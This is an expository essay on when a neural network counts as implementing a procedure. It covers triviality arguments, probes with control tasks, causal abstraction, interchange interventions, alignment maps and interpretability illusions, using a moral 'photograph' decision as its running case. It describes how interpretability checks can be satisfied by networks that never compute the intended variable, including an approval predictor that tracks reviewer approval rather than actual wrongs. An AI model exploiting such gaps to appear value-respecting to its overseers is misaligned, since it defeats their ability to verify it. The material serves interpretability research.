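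Chalmers compares two devices to show how strange this is. One always outputs 0. The other receives a number, carries out a long calculation to determine whether it is prime, and then outputs 0 either way. If the first device has an input memory and a dial, it implements the second on the simple mapping account. Suppose the number is 9. At successive steps the memory holds "9", then "9, nothing", then "9, nothing, nothing". The mapping can take these states to "about to try dividing by 2", "2 fails, about to try 3" and "3 works, so 9 is not prime", but only the person who built the mapping has done any division.

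Chalmers leaves open the option of requiring that the memory affect the output, but he has doubts about it because the real prime tester's calculation does not affect its output either. He prefers to describe computations with automata whose states have several separate parts, which far fewer systems implement.

A language model already has, in effect, an input memory. To produce each new word, it draws on the text of the conversation so far, up to some maximum length. That text serves as a list of its inputs, so if the construction works at all, it works for language models.

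It also works for the giant lookup table that the philosopher Ned Block made famous. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He uses the table as a counterexample to a generous version of the opposite view, which defines conversational intelligence as the disposition to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. The table replies sensibly without thinking about anything. Chalmers describes it as a tree with an output listed for every series of inputs. The machine's position in the tree records everything said so far, so it has an input memory built in. With a dial added, it would implement whatever automaton describes an intelligent speaker who gives the same replies. Chalmers notes that any real tree is finite, so the transitions fail at its outer edge, but he asks whether a human being with a finite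 life is any better off.

Block allows that intelligent beings can work differently from humans. He imagines Martians whose psychology differs from ours as one sound engineering design differs from another, and he thinks it would be crude prejudice to call them unintelligent for that reason. The two-licence procedure is similar, since it takes harm and consent into account in a different way.

In reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows this. That may be right about conversation, where behaviour is rich, but it doesn't help with the photograph, because there the lookup table and the constraint procedure behave alike in every possible case.

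### What the account implies about the photograph

The constraint procedure can be written as an automaton that waits for the three facts B, H and C, moves to a state consisting of B and W, and then acts if B is 1 and W is 0. Suppose the lookup table keeps a record of the three facts until it has answered. The following mapping groups the table's eight possible records into the procedure's four states.

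| Record in the lookup table (B, H, C) | State of the constraint procedure | Act? |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 001 or 011 | B = 0, W = 0 | no |
| 010 | B = 0, W = 1 | no |
| 100, 101 or 111 | B = 1, W = 0 | yes |
| 110 | B = 1, W = 1 | no |

For any combination of facts, the table enters a record that maps to the right state and then gives the right answer. It therefore implements the constraint procedure, although it never works out whether anyone would be wronged. It doesn't need a dial, because the eight combinations of facts together reach every state.

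The two-licence procedure also implements the constraint procedure, provided that it keeps a record of its inputs. Its variables L1 and L2 are both 0 when the photograph brings no benefit and no harm, and also when it brings a benefit and wrongs the friend. The constraint procedure is in different states in these two cases, so no mapping from L1 and L2 alone can match it. In a network, the units that receive the input could serve as the record if the mapping is allowed to include them.

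The approval predictor gives the same answers as the constraint procedure only while reviewers object to exactly the acts that wrong someone. But the second condition of the simple mapping account concerns only what actually happens. If no friend hides embarrassment and no reviewer is prudish in a given week, the predictor, together with a record of the facts, implements the constraint procedure for that week, and the constraint procedure also implements the predictor. Similarly, the network that reacts to the word "secretly" would count as respecting consent as long as a test included only secret violations.

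### Whether a permissive account does any harm

Some philosophers accept that a rock implements every computation but deny that this is a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Schweizer and Curtis-Trudel among those who dispute the charge of triviality.

One response is to question the step from "the rock runs the program" to "the rock has a mind". That step depends on what Chalmers calls computational sufficiency, the thesis that implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind. Without this thesis, a rock could run the same program as a brain and still have no mind. The rock doesn't converse or solve problems, so psychologists have nothing to explain and can ignore the mapping.

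This defence is less useful for a network that answers moral questions. The lookup table and the constraint procedure both give good answers about the photograph, and both sets of answers need explaining. The defender still has to say why W explains one set of answers but not the other.

Curtis-Trudel looks for the missing reason in the context. He borrows an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, who observed that a pile of playing cards has no number in itself. The number is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. This doesn't make counting trivial, because the question "How many cards are there?" specifies what to count. Curtis-Trudel proposes that a system likewise implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups the system's physical states and assigns a value to each group. Putnam needs a new scheme for every automaton he finds in the rock,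 but once a scheme is fixed, it is a matter of fact which computation the rock performs.

Some of the freedom to choose a scheme is harmless. Suppose a circuit outputs 5 volts if both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes "and" if 5 volts stands for true, and "or" if 5 volts stands for false. The same relabelling could apply to a unit in a network that is active exactly when the photograph would harm a friend who has not consented. We can describe the unit as detecting a wrong, or as detecting that the photograph is harmless or has the friend's consent, and nothing of moral importance depends on which description we choose.

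The grouping of records in the lookup table is more troublesome, because it makes W appear where nothing computes it. Curtis-Trudel thinks people who build or study a system often have good reason to choose one scheme over another. Engineers want reliable circuits, and neuroscientists group brain states according to what they know about the brain's structure. Other things being equal, a scheme that predicts a system's behaviour in a wider range of new situations is also better. He doubts there is an informative general rule for the choice, and admits that researchers who use different schemes may sometimes talk past each other.

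That is a problem when the claim is a moral one. A company could say that its network respects consent, a critic could deny it, and both could be right under the schemes they had in mind. They could settle the matter by agreeing on a purpose. If they wanted to know what the network would do when a part failed, for example, they would need a scheme that captures how its parts affect each other. This fits Curtis-Trudel's view that causal and representational requirements are schemes suited to different explanatory tasks, not rival theories of what implementation is. But the agreed purpose then rules out the lookup table, and the existence of a mapping alone still proves almost nothing.

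### Correct answers and powerful probes

Someone who accepted the simple mapping account without any such restriction would need only correct answers and a record of the inputs to conclude that a network runs the constraint procedure. Examining the rest of the network would add no evidence, since a suitable mapping exists whatever researchers find there. On lists of sixteen numbers, the one-stage and two-stage sorting networks would each implement the other's procedure, even though only the two-stage networks could sort longer lists.

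Interpretability researchers encountered a practical version of this problem with probes, which are mappings from a network's activations to a property such as whether a word is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. The input memory in Chalmers's construction likewise preserves the input, and the mapping supplies the rest of the computation.

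Hewitt and Liang devised a control task to measure how much of a probe's accuracy came from the probe itself. They studied ELMo, an early language network, and trained probes to label each word with one of 45 grammatical categories. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, which it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe had to memorise the categories word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

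A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real categories and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real categories but only 71.2% on the random ones. Cutting the larger probe's hidden layer to 10 units lowered its score on the random categories to 80.6% and barely changed its score on the real ones. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer made it easier to recognise individual words.

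Later researchers kept the baseline but disputed the details. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label creates an unnatural task, best suited to pure memorisation. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but it always has the same label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on a control task must come entirely from the probe, since the network's activations may contain helpful information.

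Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats low selectivity as a sign that researchers cannot tell whether a probe has relied on spurious features. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

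Restricting the probe in this way helps against memorisation, but it would not expose the lookup table. There are 256 ways to label the eight combinations of B, H and C with yes or no. A powerful probe can learn all of them from the table's record of its inputs, while a linear probe can learn only 104, including W. To read W, the linear probe subtracts C from H and checks whether the result is above one half, which happens in exactly the two cases where showing the photograph would wrong the friend. The probe would therefore read W perfectly even though the lookup table never works W out.

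## Causal accounts: matching what would happen if inner states were changed

Someone could check whether W affects the lookup table's answer by changing W and seeing whether the answer changes. Causal accounts make this check part of the definition of implementation, so that a system implements a procedure only if changing the system's inner states would have the same effects as changing the procedure's matching variables.

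### States made of separate parts

Chalmers bases his account on the combinatorial state automaton. The states of an ordinary finite-state automaton, such as A and B, have no inner structure. The state of a combinatorial one is a list [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and each component can take a finite number of values. A rule for each component determines its next value from the whole previous list and the current input, though often only a few neighbouring components affect the result.

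A physical system implements such an automaton if its inner states divide into parts, one for each component, and the states of the parts map to the values of the components so that all the transitions match, including those from combinations of values that never arise. Chalmers also requires each component to have its own physical region.

These automata can't compute anything that ordinary finite-state automata can't, but far fewer systems implement them. Adding an input memory, which let a device that always outputs 0 pass for a prime tester, is no longer enough. Suppose we put an input memory into each of three parts, so that the input I takes the state [a, b, c] to [aI, bI, cI]. The first part's next state then depends only on its own past and the input. In the automaton, the first component's next value usually depends on the other two components as well. If we change the second part's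 state to b′, the first part still goes to aI, and the match fails.

Chalmers found one way round this. If every part records the states of all the parts, [a, b, c] goes to [abcI, abcI, abcI], and a suitable mapping exists again. But the records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the system soon outgrows the known universe. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system could satisfy the definition this way. He still thinks the definition should exclude such a system, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

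### Which parts are independent?

*Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) argues that writing states as lists does not rule anything out by itself. We can number the values of each component, then turn the list into a single number by raising successive primes to those values and multiplying the results. For example, if 1 stands for false and 2 for true, the constraint procedure's state when B is true and W is false is [2, 1], which becomes 2² × 3¹ = 12. If both are true, the state becomes 36. An automaton with the states 6, 12, 18 and 36 can make exactly the same transitions, but its states have no parts, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

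Chalmers saw this danger, so he requires the parts to be independent. Sprevak replies that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. They are not necessary because a system could store different components as different frequencies in the same place, as AM radio does. Chalmers himself mentions computers that move a stored value around in memory, and suggests that a weaker condition might be enough.

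To show that separate regions are not sufficient, Sprevak divides an ordinary object into regions that share borders. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any automaton we like, and we can treat whatever happens at the borders as the signals the regions exchange. The whole object then goes through the states of any combinatorial automaton. Brown (2012) also suggests in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* that finite combinatorial automata without inputs have trivial implementations.

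One reply to Sprevak uses Chalmers's calculation about growing records. If the regions only have to go through the right states once, Sprevak has matched a trace, as Putnam did. But if each region has to respond correctly to every possible combination of its neighbours' states, regions with no suitable mechanism would have to record everything, and the records would become unmanageably large. Sprevak says extending his construction to cases that never arise is not hard, but he doesn't do it. His complaint that nobody has defined independence, which he thinks depends on what the parts represent, is harder to answer.

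Brown also objects that a combinatorial automaton can do any computation in one step. It could go straight from B, H and C to the answer. To describe a procedure, we also need to specify which variables it computes from which others.

### Two routes to the same result

Geiger and colleagues do this by describing both the network and the procedure as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes its value from other variables. In the constraint procedure, for example, one mechanism computes W from H and C, and another computes the answer, A, from B and W. A is 1 if the system acts. To run the model, we set the inputs and compute the other variables from them. To intervene on a variable, we replace its mechanism with a fixed value and leave the other mechanisms alone. On the input (1, 1, 0), W is 1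 and A is 0. If we fix W at 0, A becomes 1, although H and C still describe a wrong. A network is also a causal model, with a variable for each unit.

To compare a network with a procedure, we sort the network's units into groups that do not overlap. Each variable of the procedure gets a group, and units that we want to ignore go into a leftover group. For each variable, a map translates the activations in its group into a value of that variable. Taken together, these maps give a function τ that translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the procedure. They also give a function ω that translates interventions on whole groups into interventions on the procedure's variables. The procedure is a constructive abstraction of the network if

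τ(run(network after *i*)) = run(procedure after ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that ω can translate. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and then run the procedure. Both routes must lead to the same values for all the procedure's variables. If we leave the inner states alone, this is roughly what the simple mapping account requires on every possible input. The interventions are what the causal account adds.

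*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such abstraction loses detail only by ignoring some units, merging several units into one variable, and merging several values into one value.

### A network built to match

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with the small network that decides whether two pairs of numbers are both equal or both unequal. Their procedure sets E₁ to 1 if the first pair is equal, sets E₂ to 1 if the second pair is equal, and answers yes if E₁ = E₂. The first two units of the network's first layer form the group for E₁, the other two form the group for E₂, and the output unit corresponds to the answer. They leave out the other layer of four units between the first layer and the output.

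Let *d*₁ be the sum of the two units for the first pair, which is 0 if the pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and let *d*₂ be the same for the second pair. The four units in between compute max(0, *d*₁ − *d*₂), max(0, *d*₂ − *d*₁), *d*₁ and *d*₂. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others, which gives

*y* = max(0, |*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂)).

If both pairs are equal, *y* is 0. If both are unequal, the sum inside the brackets is −1.98, so *y* is again 0. If only one pair is unequal, *y* is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. An output of 0 therefore means yes, and a positive output means no.

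Setting the units for the first pair to (1, 0) on the input 1, 1, 0, 0 changes the network's answer to no. The procedure gives the same answer, because E₁ becomes 0 while E₂ stays at 1. If we also set the units for the second pair to (0, 1), *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both 1, and the network answers yes again. So does the procedure, since E₁ and E₂ are now both 0. The comparison only covers activations that occur on some input, so it excludes, for example, setting both units of a pair to 1, which no input does.

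The 2023 paper checks a larger network of the same kind, which takes shapes rather than numbers as inputs. Three shapes in four positions give 81 possible inputs. Replacing the state for either pair with its state on another input gives 81² = 6,561 combinations, and replacing both from separate inputs gives 81³ = 531,441. Geiger and colleagues provide code confirming that the network and the procedure agree in every case.

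### Scoring the replacements

All of these replacements are interchange interventions. The input that the network is processing is called the base, and the input that supplies the replacement is called the source. Erik, a researcher who compared several such methods with colleagues on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that this is convenient because researchers don't have to write down how the network encodes a variable. They run the network and the procedure on the same source, copy the group's activations from the network and the variable's value from the procedure, and insert each into the corresponding base run.

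Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements after which the network and the procedure give the same output. If the source is always the same as the base, the replacements change nothing, and the score is ordinary accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, a 2025 paper on whether interpretability methods can single out one explanation, takes a perfect score on every variable to show that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the procedure.

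That is too strong if the score compares only outputs, as Erik points out. Some steps in a procedure may make no difference to its output, and we can't tell from the score whether the network has them. In an extreme case, Chalmers's device that always outputs 0 would get a perfect score as an implementation of his prime tester, because no replacement changes the output of either device. Constructive abstraction is stricter because it also compares the inner variables after an intervention. This comparison requires explicit maps for those variables, which researchers seldom have.

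Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, replaces a network's inner states only in ways that should leave all the procedure's variables unchanged, then checks whether the network's output stays the same. For example, if a network computes W, its output should be the same whether its state for W comes from a harmless photograph or from an embarrassing one that the friend is happy to share.

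### A trained network and a rotated space

Psychologists have studied the task with two pairs, which humans and chimpanzees can learn. Some researchers argued that it requires a system that manipulates symbols, and that neural networks would not generalise correctly. Geiger and others later trained networks that did. These networks might have learned the procedure with E₁ and E₂, but nothing in their weights indicated whether they had, and no way of grouping their units produced a match.

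A smaller example from the 2023 paper shows how a procedure can be present without such groups. A model computes "*x*₁ and *x*₂" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its two hidden units do not store *x*₁ and *x*₂ separately. They store the point (*x*₁, *x*₂) after a rotation of 20 degrees:

*y*₁ = *x*₁ cos 20° + *x*₂ sin 20°

*y*₂ = −*x*₁ sin 20° + *x*₂ cos 20°

The output step undoes the rotation and answers yes if *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 2. The units have values of about (0.34, 0.94) for the input (0, 1) and about (1.28, 0.60) for (1, 1).

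Suppose we want to change only *x*₁ from 0 to 1, using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first unit from the source into the base gives (1.28, 0.94), a state that no input produces. The output step recovers a sum of about 2.20 instead of 2, and the model wrongly answers no. This happens because the model encodes *x*₁ along a diagonal direction across both units. If we instead rotate both states back, copy the first coordinate, and rotate the result forward again, we get (1.28, 0.60), and the model answers yes, as the procedure predicts.

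Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow a translation before the grouping. A translation redescribes the network's state in different variables and can be reversed, so it loses no information. They propose that a system implements a procedure if the procedure is a constructive abstraction of the system under some translation from an admissible class. The class might contain only rotations or be much wider, and how wide it should be is a difficult question.

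The proposal also defines independence more exactly than a requirement that variables occupy separate regions would. In the 2023 paper, interventions on different variables must have the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must override the first. The digits of a number meet these conditions, since we can change the tens digit of 473 to get 403 without changing the other digits. Radio signals at different frequencies also meet them, even though they share the same space.

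Researchers can search for a suitable rotation with distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. The method multiplies a layer's activations *h* by a rotation matrix *Q* and assigns some of the resulting coordinates to a variable. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, a leftover set of coordinates takes up activity that has no bearing on the behaviour. If *D* is the matrix that keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the others to zero, an interchange intervention replaces the base activations with

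*h*(new) = *Q*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*Q* *h*(base) + *D* *Q* *h*(source)]

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. The search starts from some rotation and adjusts it step by step, much as training adjusts a network's weights, until the outputs after such replacements agree with the procedure's as often as possible. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) scores the final rotation on replacements that the search did not use. It also runs the search with different numbers of coordinates and keeps the best. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studied the language model Alpaca, made this number something that the search learns as well.

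When the researchers applied the method to the trained network, they only had to rotate a hidden layer to find a perfect match with the procedure. They also found a perfect match in a second task, deciding whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". However, the state for entailment broke down into smaller states that identified the individual words, while the state for equality did not break down into states for the individual objects. In the entailment task, the network may just have been carrying the two words forward to be compared later.

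### Changing W in the photograph example

The base case is (B, H, C) = (1, 1, 0), where the photograph would amuse the guests but embarrass the friend, who has not consented. The source case is (0, 0, 0), where the photograph would neither amuse nor embarrass anyone. The constraint procedure and the two-licence procedure refrain in both cases. We now copy inner states from the source into the base.

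| Procedure | State replaced | Value in base | Value from source | Answer after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | W | 1 | 0 | act |
| Two-licence | L1 | 0 | 0 | refrain |
| Two-licence | L2 | 0 | 0 | refrain |
| Two-licence | L1 and L2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | refrain |

The constraint procedure now acts, because it has a benefit from the base case and no wrong from the source case. The two-licence procedure still refrains, because neither case contains a licence. This one replacement would refute the claim that a two-licence network runs the constraint procedure and that W is in L1, L2 or both together.

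A score over all 64 combinations of base and source is easier to misread. If we treat L1 or L2 alone as W, the two-licence procedure gives the answer that the constraint procedure predicts in 44 combinations (69%). If we treat both together as W, it does so in 40 (63%). But a unit connected to nothing would score 52 (81%), because it would fail only in the 12 combinations where replacing W should change the answer. A high interchange intervention accuracy therefore means little without a baseline or a separate score for the replacements that should change the answer.

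The lookup table is more troublesome. Suppose it records B, H and C as three separate marks before it looks up the answer. We can group the marks for H and C and read them as W = 1 when H is 1 and C is 0. Copying both marks from the source into the base turns the record into (1, 0, 0), and the table acts, as the constraint procedure does. All 64 combinations match, so the table also implements the constraint procedure on this account. The same is true of a two-licence procedure that first copies its inputs. Both match because, whatever steps come later, H and C affect the correct answer only by determining whether the act would wrong the friend. If the table stored each case as a single row number, it would have no separate groups for B and W, but a translation could turn the row number back into three marks.

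The entailment experiment suggests a stricter test of whether the supposed state for W can be broken down further. In the case (1, 1, 1), the table's answer is to act because the friend consents to the embarrassment. If we copy only the mark for C from the source, the record becomes (1, 1, 0) and the answer changes to refrain, so consent is still a separate item with its own effect. If a network has combined harm and consent into W, it should reach a stage where W still affects the answer but H and C no longer affect it separately. Constructive abstraction doesn't require such a stage, but the claim that the network computes W does.

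### The evidence a causal claim needs

Someone who claims that a network implements the constraint procedure should therefore write the procedure down as a causal model and locate each of its intermediate variables in the network. Finding W alone would not show whether the network treats W as an absolute bar or weighs it against the benefit. An experimenter can test this by using a harmless photograph with a benefit of 3 as the base and copying in the corresponding state from a case where showing the photograph does harm of size 1 without consent. A network that runs the constraint procedure will refrain, while one that subtracts the harm from the benefit will still act.

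The researcher should also predict what happens when several variables change together. In the two-licence procedure, a harmless photograph that the friend is happy to share has both licences. Setting either L1 or L2 to 0 makes no difference, because the other still permits the act. The procedure refrains only when both are set to 0. Someone who tested one variable at a time on this case would conclude that neither mattered.

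A good score for the favoured procedure isn't enough if a rival would score as well. To rule out the approval predictor, the researcher needs a source in which R and W differ, such as the friend who hides embarrassment well. Copying the state from that case into the base (1, 1, 0) makes the approval predictor act, because the reviewer saw nothing to object to, while the constraint procedure still refrains. The result shows only which facts the state responds to and what effects it has. Semantic accounts address whether that makes it a representation of wronging someone.

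The same method can identify the network that reacts to the word "secretly". The base could be the man who openly reads the diary, and the source the surprise party. A network that tracks consent objects to the man at first and stops objecting after the replacement, while a network that tracks secrecy objects only after the replacement.

Trained networks will rarely match any simple procedure perfectly. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that a network that departs from a procedure on one input is, strictly speaking, implementing a different procedure that includes the exception. They allow that the simpler procedure may still explain more. One way to choose between the two descriptions is to replace the network's inner states with states from new kinds of cases and see which description predicts the results better. An exception that merely fits the old data should no longer improve predictions.

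## Which mappings between network and procedure should be allowed

The causal account lets researchers redescribe a network's state before they look for a procedure's variables in it. Without this step, they would have missed the procedure in the trained equality network, which appeared only after a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the function that redescribes the activations an alignment map. But the paper proves that if any reversible alignment map is allowed, then under fairly mild conditions every network that solves a task implements every procedure for solving it.

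### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, meaning that they could in principle be put in a numbered list. Texts and digital images meet this condition, but inputs that can be any real number do not. Different inputs must always produce different activations in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights have this property with probability 1, if we ignore the rounding that computers do. For each layer and each answer, some setting of the layer's activations must make the network give that answer. In theory a language model may fail this condition because it can't rank certain words first, but this seems to be rare in practice. The network must also have room for each of the procedure's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer. Finally,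 the network must give the same answers as the procedure when nobody intervenes.

The photograph example shows why the conclusion follows. Suppose a network gives the right answers without ever computing W, and one of its layers has two units whose activations are different in each of the eight cases. We number the cases from 0 to 7 by reading B, H and C as a binary number, so (1, 1, 0) is case 6. We choose an alignment map that turns the layer's activations in case *k* into the pair (*k*, *k*), so either coordinate is enough to identify the case. We assign the first coordinate to W, leaving the second one over, and read it as W = 1 in cases 2 and 6, where showing the photograph would wrong the friend.

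With case 6 as the base and case 0 as the source, an interchange intervention copies the source's first coordinate into the base and produces the pair (0, 6). No photograph produces this pair, so we can choose which activations the map sends it back to. The constraint procedure acts after this replacement, so we choose unused activations that make the network act too. If we do the same for the other 55 new pairs, the network matches the constraint procedure for all 64 combinations of base and source. There are always enough unused activations, because there are finitely many inputs and activations vary continuously.

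We had to run the constraint procedure ourselves to decide where the map should send (0, 6). The network supplied only a record of the input and a way of producing each answer, much like the input memory that Chalmers added to his devices. We could have mapped the network to the two-licence procedure just as easily. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because it holds even though the mapping has to get the effects of interventions right.

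### Finding procedures in untrained networks

Proving that a map exists doesn't provide a way to find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of alignment map and scored them by interchange intervention accuracy on new examples. The simplest kind only sorted units into groups. The second was linear, like the rotations in distributed alignment search. The third was non-linear and used a reversible neural network whose size the researchers could vary.

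They first revisited the task of deciding whether two pairs are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, the procedure that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the third layer, as earlier research had found. With non-linear maps, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The apparent finding about where the network kept its variables therefore depended on the choice of map. The largest non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

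The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of small open language models. In the test sentences, two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find something, and then Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed procedure works out whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers) learned to do this. Yet non-linear maps aligned the procedure with untrained models of every size, with scores of up to 100%. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The theorem does not cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A large map trained on a million examples of correct answers can apparently learn to do the task and use the network only to produce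 the name.

Training the network still reduced how large a map had to be. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close only when training was complete.

One procedure copies the first of the four objects into an inner variable, then works out the answer from that copy and the other three objects in a single step. The theorem implies that this procedure should fit a network that solves the equality task, but its score stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. The non-linear map got more than 99% of its training examples right when there were only 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million.

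The researchers checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations, so the network had not lost the information. But it had pushed some states very close together. In the third layer, the closest states that agreed on whether each pair was equal were about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.015 for the closest states that disagreed. To recover the first object, a map would have to separate states that the network had almost merged. A suitable map may exist even if no map of practical size could learn it from a large number of examples.

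Geiger and colleagues remark that the maps were difficult to find. They were for this procedure, but Sutter and colleagues learned maps for the other procedures, including in networks that could not do the task. We therefore can't rely on practical difficulty to exclude unwanted maps.

### A circuit that skips the comparison

Geiger and colleagues constructed a small circuit, M*, that raises the same problem without any training. The ordinary procedure for the equality task, M, computes whether each pair is equal (E₁ and E₂) and outputs yes if E₁ = E₂. M* also has two inner variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal, but nothing later in the circuit depends on it. D₂, which M* computes directly from all four inputs, is 1 if the right answer is yes, and the output copies it.

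We can translate M* into M by setting E₁ = D₁, and E₂ = 1 if D₁ and D₂ are the same and 0 if they differ. For example, if the first pair is equal and the answer is no, the second pair must be unequal. In that case D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so E₂ is correctly 0. The translation is reversible. But to set E₁ to 0, we have to fix D₁ at 0 and also give D₂ a new mechanism, which makes it 1 when the second pair is unequal.

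Many people would deny that M* implements M. M* never compares the results for the two pairs, and the one result it computes separately, D₁, has no effect on the answer. Saying that M* implements M would be like saying that a network acts on consent when it looks up its verdict in a table and has a unit that records whether the friend consented but doesn't affect the verdict.

Geiger and colleagues nevertheless accept that M* implements M. They hold that a causal explanation should let us control a system and work out what would happen if things were different. The translation lets us do both, and we can change E₁ without disturbing E₂. They attribute the feeling that something is wrong to our standards for good explanations. Even if M* implements M, knowing this would not help us predict what M* does with new kinds of input.

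The control is real, but the experimenter has to supply part of the procedure by writing the new mechanism for D₂. Under such a permissive definition, almost any network that gives good answers would also count as implementing a value-respecting procedure, including one that predicts a reviewer's approval where reviewers make no mistakes. Someone who accepts the definition therefore needs a second standard for when saying that a network implements such a procedure is informative about the network. The restrictions below can serve as that standard or as part of the definition.

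### Linear maps and interpretability illusions

Most researchers use only linear maps. A linear map has to treat the whole activation space uniformly, so it can't send one awkward pair such as (0, 6) to a specially chosen place. It also can't perform the translation of M*, because no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ gives E₂. Linear maps have some independent support too, since later parts of a network can easily read information that lies along a fixed direction. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. They were inclined to count this in favour of linear maps, but could not justify the inference formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn some of the task.

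However, networks are not linear, and they may not store every variable along a direction. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a distance along that direction, so repeated symbols shared a direction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored in such a non-linear form in a large pretrained language model. But a study that assumes linear storage can't test that assumption. If a network stored consent the way these small networks stored position, the study would miss it, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the network ignores consent.

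Linear maps can also find a procedure that the network does not normally use. Sutter and colleagues summarise a dispute that began when Makelov and others described "interpretability illusions", in which changing part of a network's state alters its behaviour through a normally unused pathway. In an invented example, a network makes the photograph decision by looking up its answers in a table. It also has a unit *u* that equals W but has no outgoing connections, and a unit *v* that is 0 for every photograph. A positive *v* would make the network refrain, and a negative *v* would make it show any photograph that brought a benefit.

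A rotation of 45 degrees gives the coordinates *p* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *q* = (*u* − *v*)/√2. Suppose a researcher treats *p* as W. In the base case (1, 1, 0), *u* is 1, so *p* and *q* are both about 0.71. In the source case (0, 0, 0), both are 0. Copying *p* from the source and rotating back gives *u* = 0.5 and *v* = −0.5. The negative *v* makes the network show the photograph, as the constraint procedure predicts. When *p* is instead copied from a case with a wrong into a case without one, *v* becomes 0.5 and the network refrains. All 64 combinations of base and source match the procedure, although neither *u* nor *v* influences the network's ordinary decisions.

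Wu and others replied that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they are illusions depends on the definition of causation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that they also argued that the method still serves its purpose of predicting and controlling behaviour. This is a good answer for someone who only wants to steer the network, but a claim that the network decides by working out W is about its ordinary operation, where *v* is always 0. In this example, a researcher could expose the problem by checking whether replacements produce activations that ordinary inputs also produce, since no photograph gives *u* = 0.5.

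### Individual neurons

A stricter rule would allow no translation and require each variable to have its own group of neurons. The map could then compute very little itself, and researchers could say exactly which parts of the network carry each variable.

Sutter and colleagues describe a large debate about whether networks store information in this way. Many studies have found neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, although some neurons represent a single meaningful one. For the trained equality network, the rule would give the wrong result. Rotating a layer's activations and undoing the rotation in the next layer need not change what the network does, so it seems arbitrary for the procedure it runs to depend on the rotation.

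The rule also fails to single out one procedure. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied networks small enough for researchers to check every group of units. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tested two procedures on it. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether the inputs are not both true. The other checks whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true. Both procedures fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

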